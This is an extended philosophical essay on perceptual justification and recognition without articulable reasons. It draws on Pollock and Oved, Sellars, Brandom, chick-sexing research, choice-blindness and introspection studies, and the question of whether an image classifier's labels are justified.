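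The repair explains what happens to the cataract patient. Suppose that before the operation 100 things in her house looked blue to her and 95 of them were blue. Afterwards, 200 white things look blue as well. She has good reason to think they are still white, because objects tend to keep their colours. Only 95 of the 300 things that look blue are blue, or about 32 per cent, so looking blue has become poor evidence of being blue. Until her detectors adjust, she has to think about how things look. If only one white cube had started to look blue and kept looking blue, she would eventually have been right to conclude that its colour had changed.

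This is a good account of how a birdwatcher can be justified when she cannot say why she calls the bird a goldfinch, but it answers Sellars only in part. Pollock and Oved say they are unsure what it means to call the image conceptual, and that every theory has to explain how we get from an image to a belief. Direct encoding explains this step for "That is above that", because the image already represents the relation. But the image does not represent the bird as a goldfinch, and the justification for that belief comes from how the detector links the image to the thought.

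Someone who had seen wolves only in snow might acquire a wolf-detector that also responded to huskies in snow. On the repaired principle, she would be justified in believing that a husky in snow was a wolf until she learned of this flaw. Pollock and Oved can accept this because they ask whether a person follows the norms built into human thinking, and someone may generalise from an unrepresentative sample in good faith. Sellars would object that she is merely responding as a faulty thermometer does, at least if she has no idea how reliable she is.

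### Whether an experience can be irrational

A misperception may come from a bad detector, which may be nobody's fault, but it may also come from a person's own unreasonable beliefs. In a kind of case the philosopher Susanna Siegel discusses in *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When they meet, her belief makes his neutral face look angry to her, and she takes this as confirmation. (DR) as it stands implies that Jill is now defeasibly justified, even though the apparent evidence came from the belief it is supposed to confirm.

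Siegel concludes that experiences can be rational or irrational, depending on how they came about. Jill's experience is irrational because an unreasonable belief produced it, so it gives her less support than the same experience would give someone without that belief. Siegel thinks this is true even if Jill doesn't know that her belief produced the experience, whereas on a more cautious view she loses her justification only when she finds out.

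An obvious objection is that no one can be held responsible for how things look to them. We can ask Jill to reconsider her belief that Jack is angry, but it would be strange to ask her to reconsider how his face looks. Pollock and Oved describe a statue with hollows that appear to bulge outwards in a certain light. The hollows still appear to bulge to a viewer who knows what they are, and nobody would call that viewer irrational.

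Siegel's defenders can reply that we cannot change most of our beliefs at will either, yet we still call some of them irrational. Jack's face also differs from the statue. If Jill's belief makes his face look angry, it should stop looking angry when she gives up the belief, so her experience does respond to her reasons, though indirectly. Breed argues that perception entitles us to claims even though we have done nothing to earn the entitlement. If he is right, our lack of control over experiences does not stop them from helping to justify claims. But a thing can entitle someone to a claim without being rational itself, as a train ticket entitles its holder to travel.

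Pollock and Oved, relying on psychological research by Zenon Pylyshyn, hold that our beliefs affect recognition but do not change the visual image. For example, a teacher may recognise a student in class but fail to recognise him in a grocery shop. If they are right, Jill sees the same shapes and colours in Jack's face as anyone else would, and her belief only makes her anger-detector too sensitive. We could then agree with Siegel that Jill's belief gets little support from what she sees, without saying that an experience in the narrow sense was irrational.

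### Recognition or bare seeing

Pollock and Oved's account relies mostly on recognition. Some philosophers, including Mark Johnston, William McNeill and John Campbell, start from something simpler. They hold that we know facts about objects by sight because we first see the objects and their features, in a sense of "see" that does not involve knowledge. Sylvan argues in *Non-Epistemic Perception as Technology* that such seeing only makes knowledge possible, as binoculars do. Someone who spotted a bird through binoculars may mention them when asked how she knows it was there, but she knows because she saw that it was there.

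Simply seeing the object, in Dretske's sense, is clearly not enough for such knowledge, so Sylvan concentrates on the seeing of features and argues with the help of a tilted octagon:

1. To see a figure's eight-sidedness is either to see it in a way that would let us tell the figure apart from one with seven or nine sides, or to recognise the shape as the shape it is.
2. We can do the former without knowing what shape we are looking at, so it is not a sufficient foundation for that knowledge.
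3. Recognising the shape is a sufficient foundation, but it is already a case of knowing something by sight.
4. So no seeing of the feature that comes before knowledge can be the foundation of the knowledge.

The argument resembles the dilemma Sellars posed for his opponents. A defender of the simpler starting point might propose an intermediate case, in which the figure looks eight-sided to someone who does not believe that it is. Sylvan answers that even this person recognises which shape the figure appears to have. That may be so, but she need not know anything about the figure itself, just as someone who sees a straight stick in water as bent does not know that it is bent. The argument therefore remains weakest in its treatment of the intermediate case.

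Sylvan also argues that recognition often cannot be a hidden inference. When black squares cover parts of a figure, we may see an irregular shape behind them even though regular octagons stand on either side, because the visual system continues the visible edges. A person who inferred the shape this way would be reasoning badly, yet Sylvan thinks that if the shape is irregular, we can know that by looking. Similarly, Sylvan, a fan of David Bowie, can see at once that a certain picture does not show the singer's real face, but cannot say what gives it away.

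These examples also bear on Siegel's view. She rejects what she calls the "Reckoning Model", on which a person who infers something must be aware that her evidence supports it. For example, we may infer that someone is considerate from signs we could not list. Sylvan agrees, but holds that an inference must display an ability of the person and not just of her visual system. It is doubtful that Jill displays such an ability when her belief changes how Jack's face looks to her. If she does not, we cannot criticise the experience as a bad inference of hers, although we can still criticise her for relying on it.

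### What would justify a machine's label

A user may have good reason to believe an image classifier's label, but that does not settle whether the classifier itself is justified. The theories disagree about what its justification would require.

Pollock and Oved's theory is the easiest to extend to machines, because they compare recognition to what a trained network does. But (DR) justifies a belief, not a detector's output. In people, the detector produces only a thought, which other information may keep them from accepting. Pollock and Oved give the example of someone who seems to see a transparent pink elephant floating above a seminar table and does not believe her eyes. A classifier cannot withhold acceptance in this way. To have a justified belief by their standard, it would have to be part of a larger system that could keep the label "goldfinch" from becoming a belief if the system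 learned, for example, that the light was misleading. They do not limit this ability to people, and a system called OSCAR already implements one version of Pollock's theory of such reasoning. It is less clear whether the machine would also need a visual image that it could be aware of, as people do in their account.

On Sylvan's view, the machine as a whole would have to recognise the goldfinch, and so know something about it. Its lack of conscious experience might not rule this out, since Sylvan leaves open whether some perceivers could recognise things without first seeing their features in the simpler sense. It is harder to say whether a classifier is a perceiver at all or is more like one part of a person's visual system, which knows nothing by itself.

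On McDowell's view, the machine would need experiences that already involved its concepts, and it would have to be able to ask whether what it saw was a good reason for the label. Siegel's view also assumes experiences, as well as beliefs that could distort them. The system that connected wolves with snow was biased, but it had no unreasonable belief about wolves comparable to Jill's belief about Jack.

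Sellars would require the machine to know that its own labels are reliable signs of goldfinches, and in which conditions. A share of 0.84 for "goldfinch" does not give it that knowledge, because the classifier would produce the same number if it were usually wrong about birds. Its engineers may have measured its reliability, but that gives the knowledge to them and not to the machine. Even if they stored their figure in the machine, it would still have to understand what the figure meant and be able to use it to defend a label, or to withdraw the label when the photograph was too dark.

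## Classifying reliably without being able to say why

In "Other Minds" (1946), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin considered someone who says there is a goldfinch in the garden and is asked how she knows. He noticed that this question can mean quite different things. A man who says there is a bittern at the bottom of the garden might answer "I was brought up in the fens", which explains how he learned about bitterns, or "The keeper reported it", which explains how he heard about this one. Only if he answers "By its booming" does he say how he recognises the bird.

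Such answers can be very vague. Austin contrasted "From its red head" with "Because it has a red head". The "because" answer implies that the birdwatcher needed to notice only the redness, and so that no other small British bird has a red head of any sort. The "from" answer implies only that something about this red head marks the bird as a goldfinch, and she may have no words for it. Austin thought we often know what a thing is without being able to say what we know it from, because we can recognise far more features than we have words for. Nearly everyone can recognise the smell of tar, for example, but few people can describe it except as the smell of tar.

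Austin linked "because" to cases in which we can prove what we know, and "from" or "by" to cases in which we know but can't prove it. *Making the Best of Austin's Goldfinch* (2020) calls this distinction obscure and, in clarifying it, stresses the role of lawlike general statements, presumably such as "Goldfinches have red heads", in how we credit people with knowledge. Austin also held that anyone who objects "That's not enough" must have a definite gap in mind, for example that woodpeckers have red heads too. In his view, the birdwatcher doesn't normally have to show that the goldfinch isn't stuffed.

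The birdwatcher's vague answer can still be false, because the red head may have made no difference to how she identified the bird. Austin shows that she can know what the bird is without fully describing how she recognised it, but he doesn't show that her partial description is correct.

### Sexing day-old chicks

Philosophers often discuss a more extreme case, chick sexing, in which experts supposedly can't say anything about how they classify. Egg producers want to get rid of male chicks early, but adult feathers reveal a chick's sex only after five or six weeks. In the 1920s, Japanese researchers found a quicker method that relies on a tiny bump inside the vent, the opening below the tail. According to Oregon State University's *sexing chicks*, females were supposed to lack the bump, but Kojima found doubtful bumps on many of his own female chicks. After examining 20,000 chicks, he produced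 a guide to the bumps' forms and colours. In early competitions, people examined 100 chicks in 13 minutes.

Later professionals were much faster. In *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), Horsey quotes a rate of 800 to 1,200 chicks an hour at close to 100 per cent accuracy. He also reports that experts often say they have no idea how they decide. One said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

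Horsey explains that people kept poultry for thousands of years without learning to sex day-old chicks, and that trainees now learn because teachers show them confusing examples and point out the diagnostic cues. This corrects the philosophers' version, in which trainees simply catch on after enough practice. In January 1934, Canadian Poultry Magazine likewise told learners that they could make rapid progress only by comparing a manual's photographs with live chicks.

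Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professional chick sexers, who had done the work full-time for 24 years on average. None of them, however, remembered seeing simple diagrams in training. They had sorted live chicks, and experts had checked the results. But they did know where to look. They said they looked for the bump, which they called "the bead", and some described it as round in males and pointy in females.

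Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to find the difference between male and female chicks in a published set of pictures. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the critical area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the contrast.

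To find out how much of the skill this contrast could explain, they asked 36 people with no experience of chick sexing to classify 18 of the pictures, nine of each sex. Half of these novices then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and how its shape differs between the sexes. All 36 then classified the pictures again in a new order. The five professionals also classified the pictures. Because the pictures included many rare types, the researchers also calculated scores that weighted each picture by how common its type is in real flocks.

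| Group | Correct | Correct, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Practice with the pictures does not explain the improvement, since the novices who received no instructions fell from 59 to 54.1 per cent. Still, a minute's reading is not enough to make someone a chick sexer. The professionals reported a best accuracy of about 99.4 per cent at work, where they could gently squeeze a live chick to see how the bead changed. The novices had not learned to handle chicks or to sort a thousand of them an hour.

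The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the scores. Before instruction, the pictures novices found difficult were mostly not the ones professionals found difficult, with a correlation of 0.21. After instruction the correlation was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement, which suggests that both groups were now using much the same cue. In one picture, the camera angle made a female chick's bead appear to bulge, and all five professionals called the chick male. We would expect this mistake if the bead's shape was their explanatory reason.

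The shape of the bead is probably not their only cue. The professionals also said that they matched chicks to "types". One counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar think matching to types helps with rare chicks whose beads don't show the usual contrast. An expert who sees "nothing there" may be looking at one of these chicks, in which case her explanatory reason differs from the one she has for most chicks.

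### One impression or several cues

Horsey thinks that chick sexers' inability to explain their classifications is common. Most of us can recognise chairs and tigers quickly and accurately without being able to say how. Chick sexing is unusual because it is so hard to learn. Horsey suggests that we are born with a tendency to attend to the features that distinguish faces and familiar kinds of animals, but not to those that distinguish male chicks from female ones.

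He cites evidence that people can learn regularities unconsciously, but only if they attend to the relevant features. A teacher who points out the bead directs the trainee's attention to it, and the trainee can then learn the regularities without being aware of it. This would explain why experts need training but may be unable to say afterwards which cues they use. An expert's inability to name her cues therefore doesn't show that nobody ever taught her any.

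Experienced birdwatchers can often identify a bird too far away for them to make out its separate features. They call the overall look they recognise its "jizz". They experience it as a single impression, but Horsey argues that such impressions rest on separate cues, and he supports this with experiments on reading. Skilled readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance. But when experimenters asked "Is it a flower?" and then showed the word "rows", people often said yes, apparently because they had turned the letters into a sound and taken it for "rose".

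The experiments show that readers can use separate cues without noticing. It is less certain that birdwatchers do the same, because a bird's outline isn't already divided into parts the way a word is divided into letters. The visual system also processes upright faces differently from upside-down ones with the same features, so the arrangement of features may sometimes matter as much as the features themselves.

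Horsey tells a story about the risks of relying on jizz. Some birdwatchers noticed a distant wader whose jizz none of them recognised, and a crowd gathered. When the bird landed near the hide, they saw that it belonged to a very common species and had lost its tail. The tail had evidently contributed to the impression they normally recognised the species by, even if none of them would have mentioned it. The missing tail amounts to an accidental version of the test in which we paint over part of a photograph. But the story doesn't show whether the birdwatchers relied on separate cues or a single impression, because losing the tail also changes the bird's overall shape.

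Even if recognition uses separate cues, it may not use all of them. Horsey considers a model in which the mind checks cues in a fixed order, each cue rules out some candidates, and the process stops when only one is left. Suppose a birdwatcher's mind checks the face first, and the red face rules out every local bird except the goldfinch. Then her mind never checks the wing bar, even if she later cites it.

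### Knowing without having a reason

Philosophers disagree about whether an expert who is nearly always right but can't say why knows what she is classifying. On the traditional account, knowledge requires justified true belief. Reliabilists hold that a true belief can be knowledge without a justification if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Brandom, in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* (1998), accepts this for some cases. He imagines an expert on Central American pottery who can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by looking. She doesn't trust this ability and always runs microscopic and chemical tests before she reports a result. Her colleagues have noticed that her first impression is usually right. When a test confirms that impression, her colleagues can reasonably say that she knew before she ran the test.

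Brandom also mentions being told that chick sexers believe they go by sight but really go by smell. Biederman and Shiffrar's results are hard to reconcile with this claim, because the professionals never misclassified the most common types even though they had only photographs and couldn't use smell.

Real chick sexers are a poor example of knowledge without reasons, even if they can't describe their cues. As Brandom points out, an expert who believes she is reliable has a reason to think a chick is male, namely that she is inclined to call it male and is usually right about chicks. Sellars wanted every observer to have this kind of reason. The sexers also had good evidence of their reliability. One hatchery in the 1960s paid them a cent for each correct call and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer who was right about 99.4 per cent of 1,000 chicks earned $7.84, while one who was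 right about 97 per cent would have owed the hatchery 80 cents.

A better example is a trainee who has become reliable at sexing chicks but doesn't realise it yet. Brandom thinks it is irresponsible for this trainee to believe that a chick is male, rather than just put it in the box for males. But he is willing to call even an irresponsible belief knowledge if it is true and comes from a reliable ability.

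He denies, however, that reliability could replace reasons altogether, because anyone who calls the trainee reliable is already reasoning as follows:

1. The trainee says that this chick is male.
2. In these conditions, what the trainee says about chicks is usually true.
3. So this chick is probably male.

Treating the trainee as reliable means being willing to infer the third statement from the first. The trainee may have no reason for his belief, but the hatchery owner who relies on him has one. People in a community where nobody ever gave reasons might still respond reliably to chicks, but they could not treat anyone as reliable.

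Brandom also argues that facts about nature alone don't settle whether someone is reliable. In an example by Alvin Goldman, a man looks at a real barn and believes it is a barn. Unknown to him, it is the only real barn in the county, which also contains 999 convincing fake fronts. He is an unreliable judge of barns in this county. But if the other 99 counties in the state have only real barns, he may be reliable in the state as a whole. If the rest of the country is full of fakes, he is unreliable in the country as a whole. Brandom sees no fact that makes one of these areas the right one for judging the man's reliability. On his account, the verdict changes because "He is in this county" and "He is in this state" are different premises and support different inferences.

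### The parrot

A parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red may be as reliable as a person. Brandom argues in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation* that only the person makes a claim, because making an observation takes two abilities and the parrot has only one. It can respond differently to red things and to other things, much as iron rusts in wet places and not in dry ones. But it can't use what it says in reasoning. It doesn't treat "That's red" as implying that the thing has a colour, as following from its being scarlet, or as ruling out its being green.

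We can still learn from the parrot, just as we can learn the temperature from a thermometer. If we know that the parrot is reliable, we can infer from its noise that something red is nearby. The inference is ours, so it does not make the noise a claim by the parrot.

Brandom's conclusion depends on his view that a belief must be able to serve as a premise and a conclusion. Someone who credits cats with beliefs may want a less demanding view, but would still have to explain how a cat's belief differs from the state of a thermometer. Brandom's distinction also applies to creatures that can reason. A person who recited "That's red" in a language she didn't understand would, like the parrot, not be making a claim.

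### Zalabardo's objection

Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, defends the idea that objective probabilities can distinguish knowledge from a merely true belief. On his view, what matters for beliefs that we don't infer from others is how much more likely a person is to hold the belief if it is true than if it is false. He answers the barn example by counting every fake barn in the world, but giving less weight to those the man is less likely to stand in front of. The chance that he believes in a barn when there isn't one is:

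P(believes | no barn) = P(believes | fake barn) × P(fake barn | no barn) + P(believes | no barn and no fake) × P(no fake | no barn)

Suppose that a fake barn deceives him 95 per cent of the time and an empty field 1 per cent of the time. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the places without a barn where he might be standing contain a fake, weighted by how likely he is to be in each place. The probability that he believes there is a barn when there isn't one is then 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4, or about 0.57. If he believes there is a barn 98 per cent of the time when there is one, he is only 1.7 times as likely to believe it when it is true as when it is false, which is too little for knowledge. Distant fakes hardly change the figure because he is unlikely to be near them, so we need not decide whether to count places in the county or the whole state.

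This is a good answer if we can say how likely the man is to be in each place. Zalabardo assumes for simplicity that the probability depends only on distance, but the probability would be different for a man touring the whole country. Brandom could ask which facts about the man we should take into account. Zalabardo answers that the laws of nature determine the probabilities, although he doesn't work out what they imply for a particular traveller.

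Zalabardo also objects to Brandom's claim that knowledge without reasons must be exceptional. Brandom argues that people can't generally hold beliefs for which they have no reasons at all, but someone may have a reason that doesn't justify the belief. In one of Zalabardo's examples, a man correctly believes that his neighbour is drinking water, but his only reason is that he thinks she never drinks alcohol, when in fact she drinks heavily. Similarly, a chick sexer might go by the shape of the bead but believe that she goes by its colour, and have no other reason to trust her classifications. Her reason doesn't justify her belief, so if she knows the chick's sex, she knows it through reliability alone. Brandom's argument doesn't show that such cases are rare, because it applies only to beliefs held without any reason.

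This objection succeeds, but it concerns only what turns a true belief into knowledge. Zalabardo accepts that it does not affect the argument Brandom uses to exclude the parrot, which is about what makes something a belief.

### Relying on a classifier's label

An image classifier is in much the same position as the parrot. A user who knows that it is reliable has a reason to trust its label, just as the hatchery owner has a reason to trust a chick sexer without knowing what she looks at. On Brandom's account, the classifier itself has no reason for the label, because it does not treat "goldfinch" as a reason to reject "bunting" and so makes no claim that a reason could support.

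The user's reason to trust a label also depends on where the photographs come from. Suppose a classifier gives the label "goldfinch" to 90 per cent of photographs of goldfinches and to 1 per cent of photographs of other birds. In a test with 500 of each, it gives the label 455 times, and 450 of those labels, or 99 per cent, are correct. A user then runs it on 1,000 photographs from a garden, only ten of which show a goldfinch. It labels nine of these correctly, but it also gives the label to about ten other birds, so more than half of its "goldfinches" are something else. The classifier is still 90 times as likely to give the label to a goldfinch as to another bird, but a user who knows only the test result would trust the label far too much.

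Reliability can also depend on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer. The system that connected wolves with snow would have passed a test in which all the wolves stood in snow and no other animals did. Someone who used it where people walk huskies in winter would be much like the man among the fake barns. Even when the system labelled a wolf correctly, the user could not safely rely on the label.

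A user can have a good reason to trust a label that nobody can explain, as long as the evidence of reliability comes from similar conditions. It is harder to say whether the classifier lacks reasons only because it is so simple. An engineer could add a table from which it derived "bird" and "not a bunting" whenever it gave the label "goldfinch". Brandom would also want it to be able to respond to challenges, and it is unclear how much of this ability a machine would need before its label counted as a claim. Zalabardo has argued elsewhere that we can distinguish beliefs from instrument readings without appealing to reasons, so he could accept on other grounds that a machine has beliefs.

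Checking whether a classification is correct does not reveal what produced it. When chick sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open to settle the matter. This showed the chick's sex but not which cue had misled one of them. Biederman and Shiffrar found the cue by asking Carlson where he looked, then testing whether novices who used it would make the same mistakes as professionals. The test was necessary because people can be sincerely wrong about what they relied on, as experiments on the reasons they give for their choices have shown.

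## The reasons people give for what they see

A birdwatcher who says she called a bird a goldfinch "because of the red face" gives a good reason for the classification, but she could be wrong that she relied on it. Psychologists have mostly studied such mistakes by asking people about their preferences and their opinions of others, so applying the results to identifying birds takes some care.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

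Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In one experiment, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when asked why, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers then asked whether position could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson could only guess that shoppers may look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen the later items.

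The passers-by clearly missed something that affected their choice, but they may still have given their actual reasons. Suppose a woman said that the right-hand pair was the sheerest. If it looked sheerer to her because she examined it last, then its sheerness was her motivating reason, although it was no sheerer than the others. Its position explains why she took it to be sheerer, just as the evening sun explained why the birdwatcher took a young goldfinch's face to be red. Hardly anyone thinks that position on a table affects quality, so it was probably nobody's motivating reason. But sheerness may also never have crossed her mind until the interviewer asked, and the experiment cannot show which happened.

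Nisbett and Wilson concede that their participants may often have been right that something other than position mattered more, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold, and then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. These were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The latter group said these traits had made them like him less, when disliking him had actually made the traits seem worse. This mistake is harder to excuse than the one about the stockings, because the students identified the right two things but reversed cause and effect.

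### Shared theories about causes

Nisbett and Wilson think that when people explain a judgment, they work out what would plausibly lead someone to such a judgment, rather than remembering how they made it. To do this, they use theories about causes that they share with other people. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may be applying the theory that people enjoy parties when they like the guests.

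If so, an outsider who knows only the general situation should give much the same explanation. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. They varied five details: whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said how each detail had affected each judgment. Observers who had not read the file said how such details would affect their judgments.

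The table gives the correlations. A value of 0 means no relation.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about what had affected their judgments of intelligence, but the observers' predictions were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report shows awareness of a process only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

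This standard is sensible, but the experiment is weaker evidence than the figures suggest. Each correlation compares only five details. The readers and observers would also agree about intelligence if the readers knew by introspection and the observers by theory, so the argument depends on the mistakes they shared about the other three judgments. Critics who reanalysed the data found signs that the readers had some access to their own processes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that the review of earlier research was selective, and that the results may reflect "demand characteristics", the cues from which participants guess what an experimenter expects of them.

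Nisbett and Wilson thought the matter was already settled for perception itself. They say it would be absurd to ask someone how much she relied on converging parallel lines to judge distance. They also observe that people are usually stumped by questions about how they perceive or remember something, but answer fluently when asked why they like someone. The birdwatcher is somewhere in between. She has no idea how her visual system separates the bird from the branch, but she may have read in a field guide that goldfinches have red faces. If someone who had read the same guide but never seen this bird would give the same reason, the birdwatcher's answer is not evidence of introspection, even if it correctly states why she saw a goldfinch.

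### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking experiment could not show that any particular person was mistaken, because some people would have picked the right-hand pair by chance. In 2005, the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues published an experiment that could identify individual mistakes. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the person had rejected. The participants then explained their choice with the wrong photograph in front of them, and they also explained three ordinary choices.

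Two people saw how the trick worked and were left out, leaving 354 swaps. The others noticed only 46 of these, or 13 per cent, at the time. Adding every swap that people later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers called the effect "choice blindness".

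The reasons people gave for the swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for their real choices. About 13 per cent of the reasons applied only to the face the person had rejected, so they cannot have been reasons for the original choice. One man, for example, said that he liked earrings. About another 11 per cent applied only to the face the person had really chosen. One woman said that she had chosen the face for its smile, though the photograph she was holding showed a solemn woman. Nearly a third of the reasons were too general to link to either face.

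Johansson (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the wording of the two sets of explanations by counting words and by latent semantic analysis, a statistical measure of how similar texts are in meaning. Again there were very few differences. The participants were probably not just being polite, since Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out a fear of speaking up. The effect occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. Hall (2010) secretly switched samples that people had tasted or smelled, and they detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the two tastes were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

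These are preferences, however, and someone who slightly prefers one face to another has little to check the photograph against. A classification is easier to check. If we swapped the birdwatcher's goldfinch for a bunting, the new picture would contradict the word she had just used, so she would presumably notice the swap more often.

The results also do not imply that people's explanations of ordinary choices are false. Johansson and his colleagues mention a "radical reading" of them, on which made-up reasons are normal and truthful ones need special argument. But on an ordinary trial, the person is holding the photo of the face she chose. If she looks at it and says what she likes about it, she may well mention what first attracted her. The same habit of describing whatever is in front of her would then produce true explanations on ordinary trials and false ones after a swap. The experiment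 does show that, at least in these conditions, a confident, detailed explanation is no more likely to be faithful than a vague one.

### Accurate insight into one's own choices

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence in favour of introspection. In two of its five studies, people made 100 choices between imaginary homes to rent. Each home had nine listed attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study, people chose between real films, described by attributes such as plot and dialogue. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers calculated which weights best explained each person's choices and compared these with the reported weights.

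The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 for films. Many people had considered only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people still left averages of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When the researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average of only 0.44.

Morris and colleagues also applied the test Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They showed other people all the choices a participant had made and paid them according to how accurately they worked out the weights. These observers averaged correlations of only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, although they had more information than the observers in 1977. The participants evidently knew something about their own choices that the observers could not infer, and introspection is the most natural explanation.

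People were less good at reporting how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had used only the most important one. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

This is good evidence against the claim that people generally don't know their own reasons, but it is harder to apply to a bird seen at a glance. The participants were given a list of attributes with names and values, so they didn't have to discover what they were responding to, only how much it mattered. The researchers also told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Morris and colleagues accept that people cannot report the computations in the first visual area of the brain. A birdwatcher who compares two birds feature by feature, with a field guide open, is more like their participants than one who just sees that the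 bird is a goldfinch.

### Explaining a picture to someone else

There is less research on how people explain their classifications of pictures. In *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2023) asked 62 people to explain the labels of 160 images while a camera tracked their eyes. There were eight images for each of 20 categories, including zebras, lemons, harps and sofas. Participants had to imagine teaching someone who did not know the categories, such as a very young child.

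The researchers sorted the participants by how their eyes moved. The 47 "explorative" viewers looked over more of the picture, and the 15 "focused" viewers concentrated on the main object. Explorative viewers used more words for visible features, such as a zebra's stripes. Focused viewers relied more on what they knew about the category and used more words close in meaning to the label, as "chair" is to "sofa".

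The two kinds of explanation were good for different purposes. Two experts in computer vision judged that the visual explanations would be more effective for teaching a beginner. Another 124 people tried to guess the labels from the explanations alone, and they did better with those from the focused viewers. This makes sense, because "a piece of furniture like a large chair" helps only someone who already knows what chairs are. But the first result is expert opinion, since the explanations weren't tested on beginners.

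The participants always saw the label before the picture, so the study does not show how anyone recognised a zebra. Someone who reads "zebra" and then explains the label by the stripes has given a justifying reason, but the stripes had no part in producing the label. An explanation can therefore be excellent for teaching without describing how the speaker recognised the thing. If the birdwatcher answers "why is it a goldfinch?" by listing the field marks, she may likewise have taken the question as a request for a lesson.

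Comparing the two tasks would be more informative. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) uses eye movements that Qi's group recorded while people judged what an image showed and while they explained a given label. Such recordings can show whether people look at different parts of a picture when they explain its label than when they judge what it shows. But they are only a rough guide to what people use, because someone can look at a wing without relying on it and can notice a patch of red at the edge of her vision.

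### Measuring what people use

Psychologists can find out which parts of a picture affect a classification without asking for reasons. One method, reverse correlation, adds random variation, or "noise", to a picture and records how people answer. For each point in the picture, the researchers then calculate:

influence = average noise when the answer was "yes" − average noise when it was "no"

Suppose a blurred picture of a bird has only four pixels, one each for the face, wing, belly and branch. On each trial, a computer makes each pixel's colour slightly stronger (+1) or weaker (−1), and the birdwatcher says whether she sees a goldfinch.

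| Trial | Face | Wing | Belly | Branch | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | Yes |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | No |
| 6 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | No |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | No |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Average for "yes" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| Average for "no" | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | |
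| Influence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |

The face and the wing influenced her answers equally, and the belly and the branch did not influence them. If she says she went by the face alone, her explanation is at best half right. A real picture has thousands of pixels, so researchers need many trials before the accidental differences average out.

The result describes her answers as a whole, not each one. The averages do not explain why she said "yes" on trial 3 and "no" on trial 5, even though the face was strong and the wing weak on both.

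*Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) describes a method of the same name that hides most of a picture and shows the rest through small, randomly placed windows. The parts that are visible more often when people answer correctly are the ones they need for the task. In *Show me the features! Understanding recognition from the use of visual information*, Schyns, Bonnar and Gosselin applied the method to recognising whose face was shown, telling men from women, and telling whether a face had an expression. They recommend it because researchers do not have to ask direct questions about memories that nobody can observe.

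Bubbles can also help where painting over one mark at a time would mislead us because either mark is enough on its own. Suppose the birdwatcher needs either the red face or the wing bar, and we show her two of the four pixels at a time, in all six combinations. She is right every time the face or the wing is visible, but only two times out of three when the belly is visible, and the same goes for the branch, so the method picks out both marks. If she needed both marks together, she would be right one time in three when the face was visible, one time in three when the wing was, and never when the belly or the branch was. A map of the most useful parts would again highlight the face and the wing, so we have to look at the combinations to tell the two cases apart.

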